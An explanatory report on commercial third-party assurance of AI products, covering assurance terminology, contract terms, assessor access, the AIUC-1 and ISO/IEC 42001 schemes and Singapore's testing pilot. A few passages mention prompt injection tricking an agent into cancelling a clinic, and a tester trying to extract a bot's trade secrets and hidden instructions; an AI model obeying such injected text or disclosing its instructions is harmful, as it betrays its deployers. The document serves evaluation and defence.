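# Commercial third-party assurance of AI systems: what bounded evaluations can and cannot show

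## What is third-party assurance of an AI product?

Third-party assurance of an AI product is an assessment of the product, or of the controls around it, by an organisation that neither built it nor deploys it. The assessor reports the result so that other people can rely on it. The products are mostly commercial ones, such as customer-service chatbots, tools that rank job applicants, credit models, and agents (AI systems that carry out tasks with some independence). Accountancy firms, certification bodies and specialist testing companies sell the assessments. These assessors take most of their vocabulary from financial auditing and product standards, older fields in which the same word sometimes has different meanings.

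Suppose a hospital wants a chatbot to answer patients' questions about their medicines. The vendor says the chatbot answered 96% of test questions correctly, but the vendor chose the questions, ran the test and marked the answers. Even if the vendor is honest, the hospital doesn't know how hard the questions were or whether the chatbot tested is the one it would receive. It can trust the figure, run its own test if it has the staff, or ask for a report from an outside firm.

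In this purchase, the vendor is the provider, the hospital is the deployer, and the outside firm is the assessor. A relying party is anyone who acts on the assessor's report without having commissioned it. If the vendor commissioned one report to show all its customers, the hospital is a relying party, and its insurer and regulator may be too.

The assessor also needs criteria, meaning written requirements against which to judge the system, and the choice of criteria can change the result. *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), the standard for assurance on matters other than past financial figures from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board, which sets international rules for accountants, gives the example of customer satisfaction. One evaluator might count complaints resolved and another repeat purchases, and the two would get different results for the same business. Similarly,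 a chatbot answer that gives the right dose but omits a dangerous interaction could pass or fail, depending on how the criteria define "correct".

### Who counts as a third party

ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), a vocabulary for testing and certification shared by two international standards bodies, gives the formal definitions. In a first-party assessment, the provider assesses its own product. A second party has a user's interest in the product, as the hospital does. Consumer groups and some regulators also count as second parties because they represent users. A third party is independent of the provider and has no user's interest in the product.

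An outside assessor is not necessarily a third party. If a consultant works on the vendor's behalf and under its control, ISO/IEC still count the work as first-party. A testing firm under the hospital's control does second-party work. A vendor can pay for a third-party assessment, as long as it does not control the assessor. An engagement in which the client picks the tests, edits the report and decides who sees it fits the definition of third-party assessment badly, even if the firm calls it that.

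In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) define a third party more loosely, as anyone outside the team that designs, develops and deploys the system. Read literally, this definition would include the vendor's internal audit department, though they clearly mean outside assessors.

### Assurance, audit, evaluation, certification, accreditation

*Assurance* is the umbrella term. *Government launches new consortium to build trust in AI*, an announcement from BCS, the UK's chartered institute for IT, defines it as finding out whether an AI system deserves trust and telling others the result. This includes checking whether the system is safe, secure and does what it is meant to do. *Evaluation* is an even looser term, which in AI covers almost any structured attempt to find out how a system behaves.

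The remaining terms have tighter formal definitions. In ISO/IEC's usage, *testing* determines a characteristic of an object by a set procedure, such as putting 2,000 questions to the chatbot and counting the right answers. An *audit* gathers information and judges objectively how far the object meets preset requirements. *Attestation* is the issuing of a statement that the object meets them. ISO/IEC calls this a *declaration* when the provider issues it about its own product, and *certification* when a third party issues it. *Accreditation* is a third party's attestation that a certifier or laboratory is itself competent, impartial and consistent. In Britain, the national accreditation service, UKAS, accredits the British Standards Institution (BSI), and BSI certifies the AI company, but neither accredits the chatbot.

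ISO/IEC caution that a statement of conformity does not, of itself, provide a contractual or legal guarantee. They also distinguish between *verifying* a claim, which means confirming that it is true of something that has already happened, such as the vendor's 96% test result, and *validating* it, which means confirming that it is plausible for a particular future use, such as answering this hospital's patients. An assessor could verify the 96% in full without giving the hospital any evidence of how the product would perform on its own wards.

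In practice, people use different terms for AI assurance. The DRCF, a forum of UK regulators, treats "AI auditing and assessment" as other names for it. In interviews for *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024), a market study by the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), people in financial services preferred to talk about risk management and governance, while recruiters were more comfortable with "ethical AI".

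Kim and colleagues distinguish assurance from audit in three ways. An audit examines a system's outcomes, while assurance also covers the processes behind them. Audits mostly follow deployment, but assurance can continue throughout the system's life. An audit is meant to find failures to comply, whereas assurance is meant to help the organisation improve. They acknowledge that other researchers use "audit" for much of what they call assurance.

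Accountants would probably object to the distinction by purpose. The IAASB treats a service as consulting if its purpose is to advise the client for the client's own use. An assurance engagement, by contrast, ends in a conclusion meant to raise the confidence of someone other than the party responsible for the subject matter. The two roles can also conflict, since an assessor who helps repair a system and then vouches for it is partly reviewing its own work. The ethics code underlying the IAASB's standard lists self-review among the threats to an accountant's compliance.

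### Process audits and technical tests

A process audit examines how an organisation manages its AI, while a technical test measures what the system does. Kim and colleagues take a version of this distinction from the researcher Jakob Mökander, who found plenty of work on both approaches but little exchange between them.

At the hospital's vendor, a process auditor would ask who approves a new release and what happens after a patient complains. A technical tester would ask the chatbot about drug interactions. The process audit provides less direct evidence. Kim and colleagues want assessors to do both, and acknowledge that they did not try to show that good process causes good outcomes. They rely on the widely held premise that process shapes outcomes. That premise is reasonable, but a vendor can keep excellent records and still ship a mediocre chatbot. A technical test provides direct evidence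 about one version, but very little about whether anyone will notice when the next one gets worse.

### Reasonable and limited assurance

Accountants grade assurance by how much risk of a wrong conclusion remains. The IAASB calls this *engagement risk*, the chance that the assessor gives an inappropriate conclusion when the information is materially misstated. It depends on how prone the information is to error, how likely the organisation's own controls are to miss an error, and how likely the assessor's procedures are to miss it too. The assessor directly influences only the last of these.

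In a *reasonable assurance* engagement, the assessor reduces this risk to an acceptably low level and gives a positive opinion, such as that the vendor's accuracy figure is fairly stated under the criteria. In a *limited assurance* engagement, the assessor does less work and accepts more risk. It may examine fewer items and rely on questioning staff and analyzing the figures instead of testing controls. The assessor then words the conclusion negatively, stating that nothing came to its attention to suggest that the figure is materially wrong.

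Limited assurance ranges from a level that adds clearly more than a trivial amount to users' confidence to one just short of reasonable assurance. Because the level varies so much, the IAASB requires the report to summarize the procedures. Readers who skip that summary have little idea how much confidence the conclusion justifies.

Neither grade is a statistical confidence level. The IAASB holds that the level of assurance is not ordinarily quantifiable. Reasonable assurance falls short of certainty because assessors test selectively, use judgement, and work from evidence that is more often persuasive than conclusive.

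Two more of the accountants' distinctions carry over to AI. If the vendor measures accuracy and the assessor checks the measurement, the IAASB call the work an attestation engagement (ISO/IEC use "attestation" in a different sense). If the assessor does the measuring, it is a direct engagement. If the assessor only carries out steps agreed with the client and reports the findings without a conclusion, the IAASB call the work an agreed-upon procedures engagement and do not count it as assurance. A report that reads "we put these 500 prompts to the system and 12 failed" looks much closer to this last type than to either grade of assurance.

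### What is on sale

Four forms make up most of what a buyer will meet.

- **A bespoke technical test.** The client and the assessor agree on what to measure, and the assessor measures it. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) gives the example of a BSI service that assesses algorithms, models and datasets to verify that a system performs as intended.
- **An attestation report on controls.** The familiar one is SOC 2, a format from the American accountants' body AICPA, in which an accountancy firm gives an opinion on a service provider's controls over security and, if the client includes them, matters such as privacy and availability. A clean SOC 2 report is quite compatible with a chatbot that gives wrong answers.
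- **Certification of a management system.** The standard here is ISO/IEC 42001, which UKAS describe as the first in the world for managing AI. The certificate covers the way an organisation governs its AI, so it is the product of a process audit.
- **Certification of a product or agent.** This is the newest form. In October 2026, as Bramwell (2026), in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*, reported, AICPA joined the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, the firm behind an agent standard called AIUC-1, to offer an assurance certification for AI systems and agents.

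Certification of AI management systems has moved quickly. In 2024 DSIT found no fully active certification scheme for AI assurance in the UK. By September 2025 seven certification bodies were close to finishing UKAS's pilot, with twelve more behind them. That November BSI announced that it had become the first to win UKAS accreditation, according to ITWeb's *BSI becomes first certification body accredited by UKAS, RvA* (2025).

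### How large the market is

In its roadmap the UK government puts the British market at about 524 firms and £1.01 billion of gross value added in 2024. (Gross value added is the value of what firms produce minus what they buy in to produce it, so it is smaller than their sales.) DSIT had published the same estimates in November 2024, with a breakdown that changes how they read:

| Type of firm | Number |
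|---|---|
| AI developers | 225 |
| Diversified firms | 182 |
| Specialists in AI assurance | 84 |
| Adopters that do the work in-house | 33 |

Nearly half of these firms build AI or use it themselves. The specialists contribute £0.36 billion of the total. DSIT count consulting, advice, training and software tools as well as assessments. The UK government calls third-party firms a relatively small portion of the market and gives no separate value for them, so £1.01 billion is best read as an upper limit on the value of British third-party assurance, probably well above the actual figure. The number of firms is also uncertain, because elsewhere in the same roadmap the government says its 2024 research found 161 firms and does not explain the difference.

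The data are also older than the roadmap's date suggests. The consultancy Frontier Economics did the underlying study, which Imperial College London dates to May 2024. Contracts Finder (2023), the government's procurement register, lists a contract with the firm, apparently for this work, with an end date of March 2024.

Forecasts of the UK AI assurance market's size in 2035 differ by a factor of almost three. Frontier Economics' *Unlocking the growth potential of the UK's AI assurance market* forecasts £6.53 billion, assuming that the growth of the previous five years continues even if many of the market's barriers persist. In 2025, the UK government forecast "over £18.8 billion" if the country deals with the barriers to wide adoption of AI. From £1.01 billion in 2024, the market would have to grow about 18% a year to reach the lower forecast and about 30% a year to reach the higher one.

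The £6.53 billion forecast has a stated method, but the government does not explain how it derived the higher number in the roadmap, and people have since quoted that number loosely. A ministerial statement to the UK Parliament changed it from a minimum to a maximum by saying "as much as" £18.8 billion. BCS repeated the number in June 2026, and on the same page a director of the trade body techUK spoke of six-fold growth if barriers fall. Six-fold growth is roughly the lower forecast, but the condition that barriers fall belongs to the higher one.

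Wider definitions produce far larger numbers. The Social Market Foundation, a think tank, has publicised a forecast of $276 billion worldwide by 2030. DIGIT reported that this total covers technologies for alignment, security, authentication and risk management as well as auditing.

### What makes an evaluation bounded

Almost all of this work is *bounded*, meaning the parties limit it in advance. Five limits matter, and the hospital should be able to find each one in the report.

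The assessor examined one release of the chatbot, with particular instructions and settings, and tested it only for certain risks. An assessor who looked for wrong doses and leaks of patient data may never have checked whether the chatbot serves patients with poor English. Access also varies widely. The UK government describes a range from "white box" access, which covers the inner workings of the system, down to access to the relevant documents alone, and assessors often struggle to get what they need. The tests also cover only a small share of use, perhaps a few thousand conversations out of the millions that patients will eventually have.

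The last limit is the evaluation period, which is often a few weeks. Certifiers can partly address this through what ISO/IEC call surveillance. They repeat their assessment activities at intervals to keep the statement of conformity valid, and can suspend or withdraw it if the product or organisation no longer meets the requirements. A one-off technical test has no such mechanism unless the client pays for another test.

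## How is an assurance engagement contracted and carried out?

The parties set the limits of a bounded evaluation in a contract that outsiders can seldom read. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) note in *Frontier AI Auditing*, a proposal for auditing the companies with the most advanced models, that developers who give assessors non-public access usually set bespoke terms that the public rarely sees. Contracts for ordinary commercial products are probably no easier to find. But certification schemes publish some of their rules, and at least one academic team has described the terms it worked under. Together with the reform proposals, these sources give a fair idea of what a contract has to settle at each step.

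### Criteria, scope and payment

Suppose the hospital's chatbot vendor hires a testing firm. They first need criteria, and can adopt a published standard if one suits the product. Otherwise they have to write their own, and the contract should give one of them the final decision. Brundage and colleagues want assessors to be free to define metrics and criteria, rather than only check an approach the company has already chosen. The parties should also set the pass mark before testing starts, because once the results are in, the vendor may want to change it and the assessor may want to agree.

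The scope statement identifies what will be tested, which for the chatbot means the release, the underlying model, its standing instructions, the documents it can search and the other systems it can reach. Zeltser warns buyers in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that if the scope is just "the agent", the certificate probably doesn't apply to the setup they will use. Brundage and colleagues describe a related mistake, the "abstraction error", in which an assessor examines one component and draws a conclusion about the whole system. For instance, the vendor might have the language model tested alone when the wrong doses come from an outdated leaflet in the chatbot's document store. The contract also needs a rule for handling a new release that the vendor ships during the assessment.

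The client usually pays, which gives the assessor a reason to please it. Making the fee payable whatever the result weakens that incentive a little. Brundage and colleagues would also require assessors to disclose their financial relationships, and would standardize the terms of engagement so that companies can't shop around for a lenient auditor. The price should include at least one retest. Otherwise, the vendor has to decide whether to buy one just after receiving a bad result.

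### Access and confidentiality

What an assessor can conclude depends heavily on what the client lets it see.

| Access | What the assessor can do | What it can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | Put questions to the product and score the replies | How often this version fails these tests, but rarely why |
| Internal traces | Read logs of the documents retrieved, tools called and steps taken | Where a failure arose, and whether a right answer came from a faulty step |
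| Model weights (the numbers a model learns in training) | Run modified copies and examine the model's internal activity | Whether the model has abilities or weaknesses that ordinary questions did not bring out |
| Documents and staff | Read policies and incident records, and interview people | How the company builds, approves and changes the product, but little about how it behaves |

These kinds of access complement each other. An assessor with the weights but no access to staff could learn a lot about the model but nothing about who approves a release. Many vendors can't hand over the weights because they rent a model from a larger company. For a typical chatbot, logs and configuration files are often the most useful things to request, partly because they help the assessor check that the version being tested is the one customers get. An assessor who sees only outputs may have to trust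 the vendor on this.

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which depend largely on how much the assessor has to take on trust. At the lower levels, the assessor relies more on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about the properties of a particular system. AAL-1 corresponds to the best current practice in AI. At AAL-2, the assessor uses more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and examines the company more broadly. AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet technically or organisationally feasible. Only at AAL-4 could an assessor rule out material deception by the company.

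The scale is for frontier developers, but it is sobering for buyers of ordinary products too. If the best current audits can't rule out deception, a four-week test of a chatbot almost certainly can't. (The proposal's long author list includes two people from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which sells certification, and several from other assessment organisations. They have a professional interest in deeper audits, though that doesn't make them wrong about access.)

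Assessors usually sign a confidentiality agreement to protect the client's trade secrets, and Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material only to part of the assessor's team, on the client's premises. The agreement needs an exception for emergencies, which should state whether and how soon the tester may tell the hospital or a regulator if it discovers that the chatbot is giving patients dangerous advice. The tester should also keep at least some of the test questions secret from the vendor, which could otherwise tune the next release to pass.

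The client may still refuse to show the assessor some material. In the assurance framework by Kim and colleagues, the lowest of four overall grades is for systems that the assessor had too little access to evaluate. A commercial contract should include a similar provision. Without one, a client could withhold awkward material and still receive a respectable-looking report on the rest.

### Gathering evidence and testing

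Kim and colleagues also give an unusually concrete procedure for gathering evidence. It consists of a matrix of who is responsible for what, interview questions, a "maturity matrix" for grading, and a report template.

The assessor first identifies the system's leaders, designers, developers, deployers and end-users, and the communities it affects. The assessor then uses the responsibility matrix to decide which stages of the system's life to ask each person about, from the original case for using AI to monitoring after release. The assessor also collects the data, source code, models and documentation.

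The assessor then uses the maturity matrix, which divides each stage into subcategories, to rate each subcategory as Lagging, Basic, Intermediate or Industry-Leading, once for process and once for outcome. For example, one subcategory is whether the system fits the way the organisation works. A team is Lagging on process if it never considered how staff do the task today, and Lagging on outcome if the old way is better on every relevant dimension. The assessor derives the overall grade from these ratings. The three grades above inadequate access are, in ascending order, failure to meet baseline expectations, compliance with the baseline only, and compliance with best practice. The recommendations come from the next level up in the matrix.

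This is much more usable than a list of principles, but it still leaves much to the assessor's judgement. For process in that same subcategory, Intermediate and Industry-Leading teams have both considered how the system will fit existing work and got approval for it. The difference is that the Intermediate team has "some room for improvement", and two competent assessors could easily disagree about that.

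Contracts for technical tests need some extra terms. The vendor should authorize the assessor in writing to attack the product, and may need consent from the company whose model it rents. Brundage and colleagues want governments and developers to create safe harbours that protect people who do such testing in good faith. The contract should also settle where the tests run. The live product is what matters, but attacking it might disturb real patients or expose their data. A copy is safer, but the assessor then has to check that it matches the live product.

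### From draft findings to the final report

The assessor normally shows the client a draft, partly out of fairness, since the tester may have misread a log or used an old release. The draft review is also the client's best chance to soften the result. Brundage and colleagues recommend a structured opportunity to correct factual errors, with protection against undue influence on the conclusions. A contract could set a deadline for comments, give the client a right to correct facts, and include a section of the report where the client can disagree in its own words. The vendor could then point out that one "wrong" dose was right under a newer guideline, but could not have a failed interaction test moved to an appendix.

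The parties also have to decide who may see the final report and who may publish it. Brundage and colleagues would give the full report to the company's board and executives, and in some cases to regulators, while outsiders get a summary or a redacted version. This can work if the public version keeps the scope, the level of assurance and the reasoning, and marks what is missing. Publication rights matter even more, because a vendor with sole control can commission three assessments and publish only the best. A reasonable compromise is to let the vendor keep a report private unless it quotes from it or advertises the result, in which case it must make the whole report available to customers.

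A relying party's weakest point tends to be liability. If the assessor was careless, the vendor can sue under the contract, usually for damages up to an agreed cap. The hospital has no contract with the assessor, and the report may well include a disclaimer of responsibility to anyone except the client. If the hospital intends to depend on the report, it should ask to be a named addressee or get a separate letter in which the assessor accepts some duty to it. Neither would make the assessor liable for every bad answer the chatbot gives, because an assessor can work carefully within its scope and still miss a fault.

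### Remedy and retest

The contract should say how long the vendor has to fix any problems the tests find, how many retests it gets and whether the final report will show the original failures. Vendors would understandably prefer a report on the repaired product alone, but the original failures help the hospital judge the vendor's own checks. A chatbot that passed only after forty repairs may now be as good as one that passed the first time, but the hospital has more reason to doubt its vendor's next release.

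A retest should include new questions as well as the old ones, because repeating only the old ones mostly shows that the vendor fixed the examples it was told about. The report also needs an expiry rule. Brundage and colleagues would attach explicit conditions to each finding and automatically retire it when a key assumption no longer holds, for example because the vendor has replaced the underlying model.

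### A research contract: the pymetrics audit

*Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, 2021) describes an early audit that shows how these terms can fit together. Researchers at Northeastern University audited pymetrics, a company that used games to screen job applicants. Pymetrics paid for the audit and gave the researchers access to its source code, documentation and data, far more than an outside tester would normally get.

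Pymetrics said it checked its models against the four-fifths rule, a US guideline under which any group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the most-selected group's rate. The company and the auditors agreed on the narrow question of whether the software really did this, and the auditors found that it broadly did. They did not set out to establish whether the games predicted who would be good at a job, which an employer or a rejected applicant might care about more.

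The academics kept the right to publish their findings, but company employees co-authored the paper that reported them. Their co-authorship has advantages, since they knew the system best, but it also makes it harder for readers to tell the auditors' account from the company's. Readers still know who paid, what the auditors saw and what they were asking, which is more than the public learns from most commercial reports.

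### AIUC-1, a certification for AI agents

The most developed commercial example for agents is AIUC-1, which the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) launched in 2025. The company itself is young. Fortune (2025) reported its emergence that July with $15 million in seed funding and a plan to provide insurance, audits and certification for agents. Its standard has more than 50 controls in six areas. Sigman (2026), in *What is AIUC-1?*, describes them from the viewpoint of Schellman, an audit firm that works on the scheme:

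| Area | Examples of what an assessment covers |
|---|---|
| Data and privacy | Customer-data policies, access controls, safeguards against leaks and unauthorized training |
| Security | Adversarial tests, monitoring, defences against prompt injection (hostile instructions hidden in material an agent reads) |
| Safety | Outside testing for harmful outputs, human review of flagged ones |
| Reliability | Tests for invented answers and unauthorized use of tools |
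| Accountability | Named owners, approval processes, plans for AI failures |
| Society | Guardrails against use in cyberattacks and other threats to national security |

Some controls are mandatory and others optional. In a March 2026 breakdown, Aguardic counted seven requirements for data and privacy, all mandatory, and nine for security, some of them optional. Safety had the most, with twelve. These counts may be out of date because AIUC revises the standard every quarter. A buyer comparing two certified agents should ask which version each one met and which optional controls each vendor adopted.

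According to Sigman, the vendor and the assessor first decide which agents to include, typically starting with the riskiest. AIUC's team then looks for gaps in the vendor's policies, documents and safeguards, and helps the vendor fill them. Next, AIUC tests the agent with adversarial scenarios, and an auditor reviews the evidence and determines whether the vendor conforms. Sigman says the process usually takes four to eight weeks, while CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1* estimates five to ten weeks for companies that already have governance in place.

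The division of labour is unusual. Under the partnership that Schellman (2026) announced, AIUC runs the technical tests and issues the certificate, while Schellman independently collects audit evidence and reports on it. BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* likewise offers only the audit of operational controls. AIUC helps to repair the product and then tests and certifies it, which is close to the self-review that accountants' ethics rules warn about. It also sells insurance for agents. The outside auditor checks the paperwork and controls, but seems to be much less of a check on AIUC's own tests.

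The tests are substantial. Sensiba, another audit firm in the scheme, describes thousands of adversarial prompts and an auditor's review of production code, configuration and logs. KPMG (2026) announced in August that its aIQ Capture platform had received the certificate after more than 900 technical tests. CFO Dive reported that the tests found no critical or major vulnerabilities, but that result does not rule out less serious ones. The certificate covers aIQ Capture rather than every agent KPMG uses.

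Zeltser raises two further problems with the scope. The standard does not define an agent, so each vendor can choose what to call an agent and which of its products to submit. Documentation alone can also satisfy some of the safety and society controls. "Tested against AIUC-1" is too strong a description of everything on the certificate, since the assessor may have tested some safeguards and only read about others.

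After certification, AIUC retests the agent every quarter and the auditor returns once a year. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body that helped develop the standard, the annual review covers operational, legal and technical controls. Certified companies can add the certificate to their entries in the Alliance's registry. Zeltser advises buyers to ask for evidence from the latest quarterly retest, because the certificate reflects only the annual audit.

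### Who accredits the auditors?

AIUC authorizes the auditors for AIUC-1. This can be confused with independent accreditation because Schellman has two relevant credentials. ai-era.pages.dev's *AIUC-1*, a wiki entry, calls Schellman the first "ANAB-accredited AIUC-1 auditor", which would mean that ANAB, an American accreditation body outside the scheme, had checked Schellman's competence to audit against AIUC-1. Schellman's own announcement says only that it was the first certifier to gain ANAB accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001, the management-system standard, and that it later became the first authorized auditor for AIUC-1.

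The other firms' pages fit this reading. BSI lists accreditations from ANAB, UKAS and the Dutch body RvA, all for ISO/IEC 42001. Coalfire (2026) announced provisional accreditation as an auditor for AIUC's own programme. Sensiba held the same provisional status while it completed a witness audit, in which an observer watches a firm carry out a real engagement. In November Sensiba (2026) announced its full accreditation. None of these firms names an outside accreditor for AIUC-1, and Zeltser states that AIUC accredits the auditors itself.

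AIUC approves its own auditors, writes the criteria, runs the tests and issues the certificates, so "accredited" means less here than for a laboratory or certifier that a national accreditation body has examined. Approving its own auditors doesn't necessarily make a private scheme bad. The payment-card industry has done this for years with the assessors of its security standard.

### The joint offering with SOC 2

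In October 2026, AIUC-1 gained a more established partner in AICPA, the American accountants' body. The new offering combines SOC 2 and AIUC-1 for AI agents, according to The Professions Cloud's *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026). Bramwell reported that the partners call it the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents.

Pairing SOC 2 with AIUC-1 makes sense, though "comprehensive" is a strong word for it. SOC 2 covers a service provider's general controls, and Zeltser points out that it doesn't cover the risks specific to agents. A hospital buying an agent to book appointments would want to know whether the vendor protects its servers and whether a malicious email can trick the agent into cancelling a clinic. SOC 2 is mainly relevant to the first question and AIUC-1 to the second.

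AICPA's authority covers only the SOC 2 part of the package, and AIUC wrote AIUC-1. The criteria that accountants use for SOC 2 reports may also change soon. Ten days after the joint announcement, Umesh (2026) reported in *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update* that AICPA had opened a consultation on revising them. Anyone comparing reports from different years will need to check which criteria applied.

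### ISO/IEC 42001 and the management system

ANAB describes ISO/IEC 42001 as a model for establishing, running and continually improving an AI management system, whose design depends on the organisation's needs, objectives, size and role. Two certified companies can therefore have very different controls. The auditor checks whether the organisation has a system that meets the standard and whether it follows that system.

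This is a process audit, so a vendor could pass it with a chatbot that gives wrong doses. Sensiba says the standard doesn't measure whether a particular agent's safeguards work or how badly the agent fails when they don't. This gap is real, though Sensiba has a reason to stress it because it also sells AIUC-1 audits.

ISO/IEC 42001 has the stronger institutional arrangements. The certifier, the accreditation body and the author of the standard are separate. Certifiers must meet ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general rules for certifying management systems, which forbid them to sell management-system consulting. They may point out weaknesses but not prescribe specific solutions. Certification normally runs in three-year cycles, with surveillance audits at least once a year. ISO (2025) added ISO/IEC 42006, which sets requirements for bodies that certify AI management systems on contracts, impartiality,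 liability and competence.

AIUC-1 gives buyers more direct evidence about an agent, but it comes from a company that performs several roles at once. The ISO/IEC 42001 system separates those roles better but provides little direct evidence about any agent. Sigman recommends that companies eventually hold both, and suggests starting with ISO/IEC 42001 if their governance is mature and with AIUC-1 if their technical safeguards are stronger. This is sensible advice for vendors, although Sigman works for a firm that audits against both. A hospital buying one product should probably give more weight to AIUC-1's tests.

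### Has anyone tested the process itself?

There is little evidence on whether assurance procedures work. Kim and colleagues cite an earlier finding that about two-thirds of tools for responsible AI came without even suggestive evidence that they were usable or effective. Kim and colleagues tried to provide better evidence through two trials and six expert interviews.

The first trial, at a private firm with more than 1,000 employees, covered a tool that tagged business documents to speed up later processing. The researchers interviewed four people who worked on it. The second covered a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance, and the researchers interviewed seven people, including three end-users. The six experts worked in assurance, auditing or governance, mostly at large financial and car companies. They gave their views on the framework after a ten-minute presentation.

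Kim and colleagues report early evidence that the framework is sound, usable in different organisations and able to find problems specific to each system. They also found that assessors need flexibility and that the timing of an assessment matters. These results are encouraging for a prototype, but they don't establish much about how it would perform commercially, and Kim and colleagues call their evidence exploratory.

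The details of the trials show their limits better than the sample size does. The document tagger was already out of service and the housing tool was still in testing, so neither trial covered a system in normal use. Nobody represented the communities affected by either system, although the framework lists them among the people to interview. Members of the research team applied the framework themselves. They also used interviews from the tagger trial to help design the maturity matrix, then applied it to the tagger, so that trial was closer to fitting the matrix to a system than to testing it independently. The housing trial is better evidence because the team had revised the procedure by then.

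It would be fairly cheap to have two outside teams assess the same system separately and compare their grades. If they often disagreed, the overall grade would reflect the assessor as much as the product. Showing that assurance improves systems would take far longer. Kim and colleagues think it would require a randomized study over several years, in which some organisations used the framework and acted on its recommendations while others used a different approach or carried on as before.

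## What does a bounded evaluation test?

A typical bounded evaluation runs a few hundred inputs through one version of a product and checks the outputs for the few risks the client cares about most. The best public record comes from Singapore's Global AI Assurance Pilot, which ran from February to May 2025. Its organisers were the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency, and its non-profit subsidiary, the AI Verify Foundation. They paired 17 organisations that had built or deployed generative AI applications with 16 specialist testing firms. The AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real-World Generative AI systems* (2025) describes what the pairs did, and separate case studies give more detail.

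The pilot had five rules. Each application had to use at least one large language model (LLM) or a multimodal model, which also handles images or sound. It had to be live or on its way there, so experiments didn't qualify. The testing had to be technical, rather than a review of processes, and had to cover the whole application, not just the underlying model. The tester had to be a different organisation from the one that built or deployed the product. This last rule is looser than ISO/IEC's definition of a third party, because it sets no condition on who controls the work.

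Twelve of the applications served people inside an organisation, and five served customers or citizens. Twelve applications had a human in the loop, meaning a person who could check the output before it took effect. The AI Verify Foundation counts 16 as live, though seven of these were in beta or open only to selected users. Only three used an LLM to coordinate an agent's workflow, so the pilot is a much better guide to testing chatbots and summarisers than to testing agents.

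Each pair had to decide which risks to test, how to measure them, what inputs to use and how to mark the outputs.

### Choosing the risks

The deployers set the priorities, which depended heavily on the product's purpose. Fourtitude, which supplies a customer-service chatbot to public bodies and utilities in Malaysia, worried about answers that would offend religious, cultural or racial sensitivities. CheckMate, whose app helps people spot scams, worried that attackers would trick the app into labelling a fraudulent message as genuine.

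Some pairs started with a long list of known AI risks and rated each one for the product, as PwC did with the bank Standard Chartered. Others, including Fourtitude and its tester AIDX, started by asking what mattered to the deployer and the people affected. The AI Verify Foundation found the second approach faster and more pragmatic, but harder to justify afterwards. A regulator could reasonably ask why a risk was left out.

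Each pair then tested a subset of its priorities in the time available:

| Risk | Applications tested for it, out of 17 |
|---|---|
| Inaccuracy, including incomplete or unstable answers | 15 |
| Breach of rules specific to the use | 9 |
| Unsafe content | 9 |
| Harm to reputation | 5 |
| Unfair bias | 5 |
| Security | 3 |
| Inappropriate disclosure of data | 3 |
| Too little transparency for users | 1 |

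For each of these eight risks, one to three deployers gave it high priority but did not test for it. In total, the pairs tested 50 high-priority risks during the pilot and left 15, nearly a quarter of the total, untested.

The low figures for security and data disclosure may partly reflect how many of the applications are internal tools. But insiders can do damage too. One testing firm, Vulcan, tried to make a manufacturer's internal knowledge bot reveal trade secrets and its own hidden instructions. Security was not among the risks tested for most of these 17 applications, though someone who hears only that an outside firm tested a product might assume the firm had tried to break into it.

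### Turning a risk into a number

A metric turns a worry such as "the chatbot may be unfair" into something a tester can measure. The tester of MIND Interview's tool for screening job candidates calculated impact ratios by sex, by race and by the two combined. These ratios compare selection rates in the same way as the four-fifths rule in the pymetrics audit.

Changi Airport's chatbot shows why one metric is often not enough. A chatbot that refuses every question never produces unsafe content, but it can't help a traveller find a gate. The airport's testers therefore also measured false refusals, the share of refused requests that the chatbot should have answered.

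Standard Chartered wanted to test an application that drafted emails to wealthy clients. PwC measured how often the drafts invented things or contradicted their sources, and how similar the drafts were when the inputs stayed the same. The similarity score measures only consistency, so an application that made the same mistake every time would score very well.

Metrics with the same name can also measure different things. Testers often use a "faithfulness" metric to compare an answer with its source documents. The AI Verify Foundation warns that some versions measure how far the documents support the answer, while others measure only whether the documents contradict it. (For explanations, "faithfulness" means how far an explanation matches what actually produced the output.)

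Suppose the hospital's chatbot makes ten statements about a medicine. The leaflet supports seven of them and doesn't mention the other three. The answer scores 70% if the metric requires support, but 100% if it only penalises contradictions, even if one of the three unsupported statements is an invented dose for children. The stricter metric, however, also penalises true and useful advice that the leaflet omits. Neither metric checks whether the leaflet itself is correct. A buyer who sees "98% faithful" in a report should first ask how "faithful" is defined.

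Averages cause a similar problem, because a standard score for summaries may give equal weight to every claim in the source. In a summary of a colonoscopy report, getting the number of polyps wrong could make the summary useless, even if everything else is right. The foundation recommends that subject experts approve both how each metric is defined and how testers implement it, which seems like the minimum for a medical product.

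### Finding test data

Testers in the pilot drew their inputs from four sources, and many used more than one:

| Source | Applications | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation of unusual but innocent use | 10 | Guardrails AI invented types of traveller and generated large numbers of questions they might ask the airport's chatbot |
| Data specific to the product | 9 | Verify AI had an LLM write questions from the document behind an insurer's road-safety chatbot |
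| Red-teaming, or deliberate attempts to make the product misbehave | 7 | PRISM Eval made thousands of attempts to draw unsafe content from the airport's chatbot |
| Standard benchmarks | 5 | AIDX ran general content-safety tests on a health chatbot from Synapxe |

Benchmarks are ready-made sets of questions with agreed answers or marking rules. They suit general risks such as toxic language and let a buyer compare products. They can't test whether a chatbot answers correctly from the deployer's own documents, because whoever wrote the benchmark never saw those documents.

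Data made for one product solves that problem but can introduce others. If an LLM writes questions from a road-safety manual, the manual will answer most of them. Real users also ask about things it doesn't cover, and they make more spelling mistakes. Resaro dealt with some of this when it tested an anti-money-laundering assistant from Tookitaki. It took 100 ordinary queries, inserted errors, and tampered with the numbers and logic.

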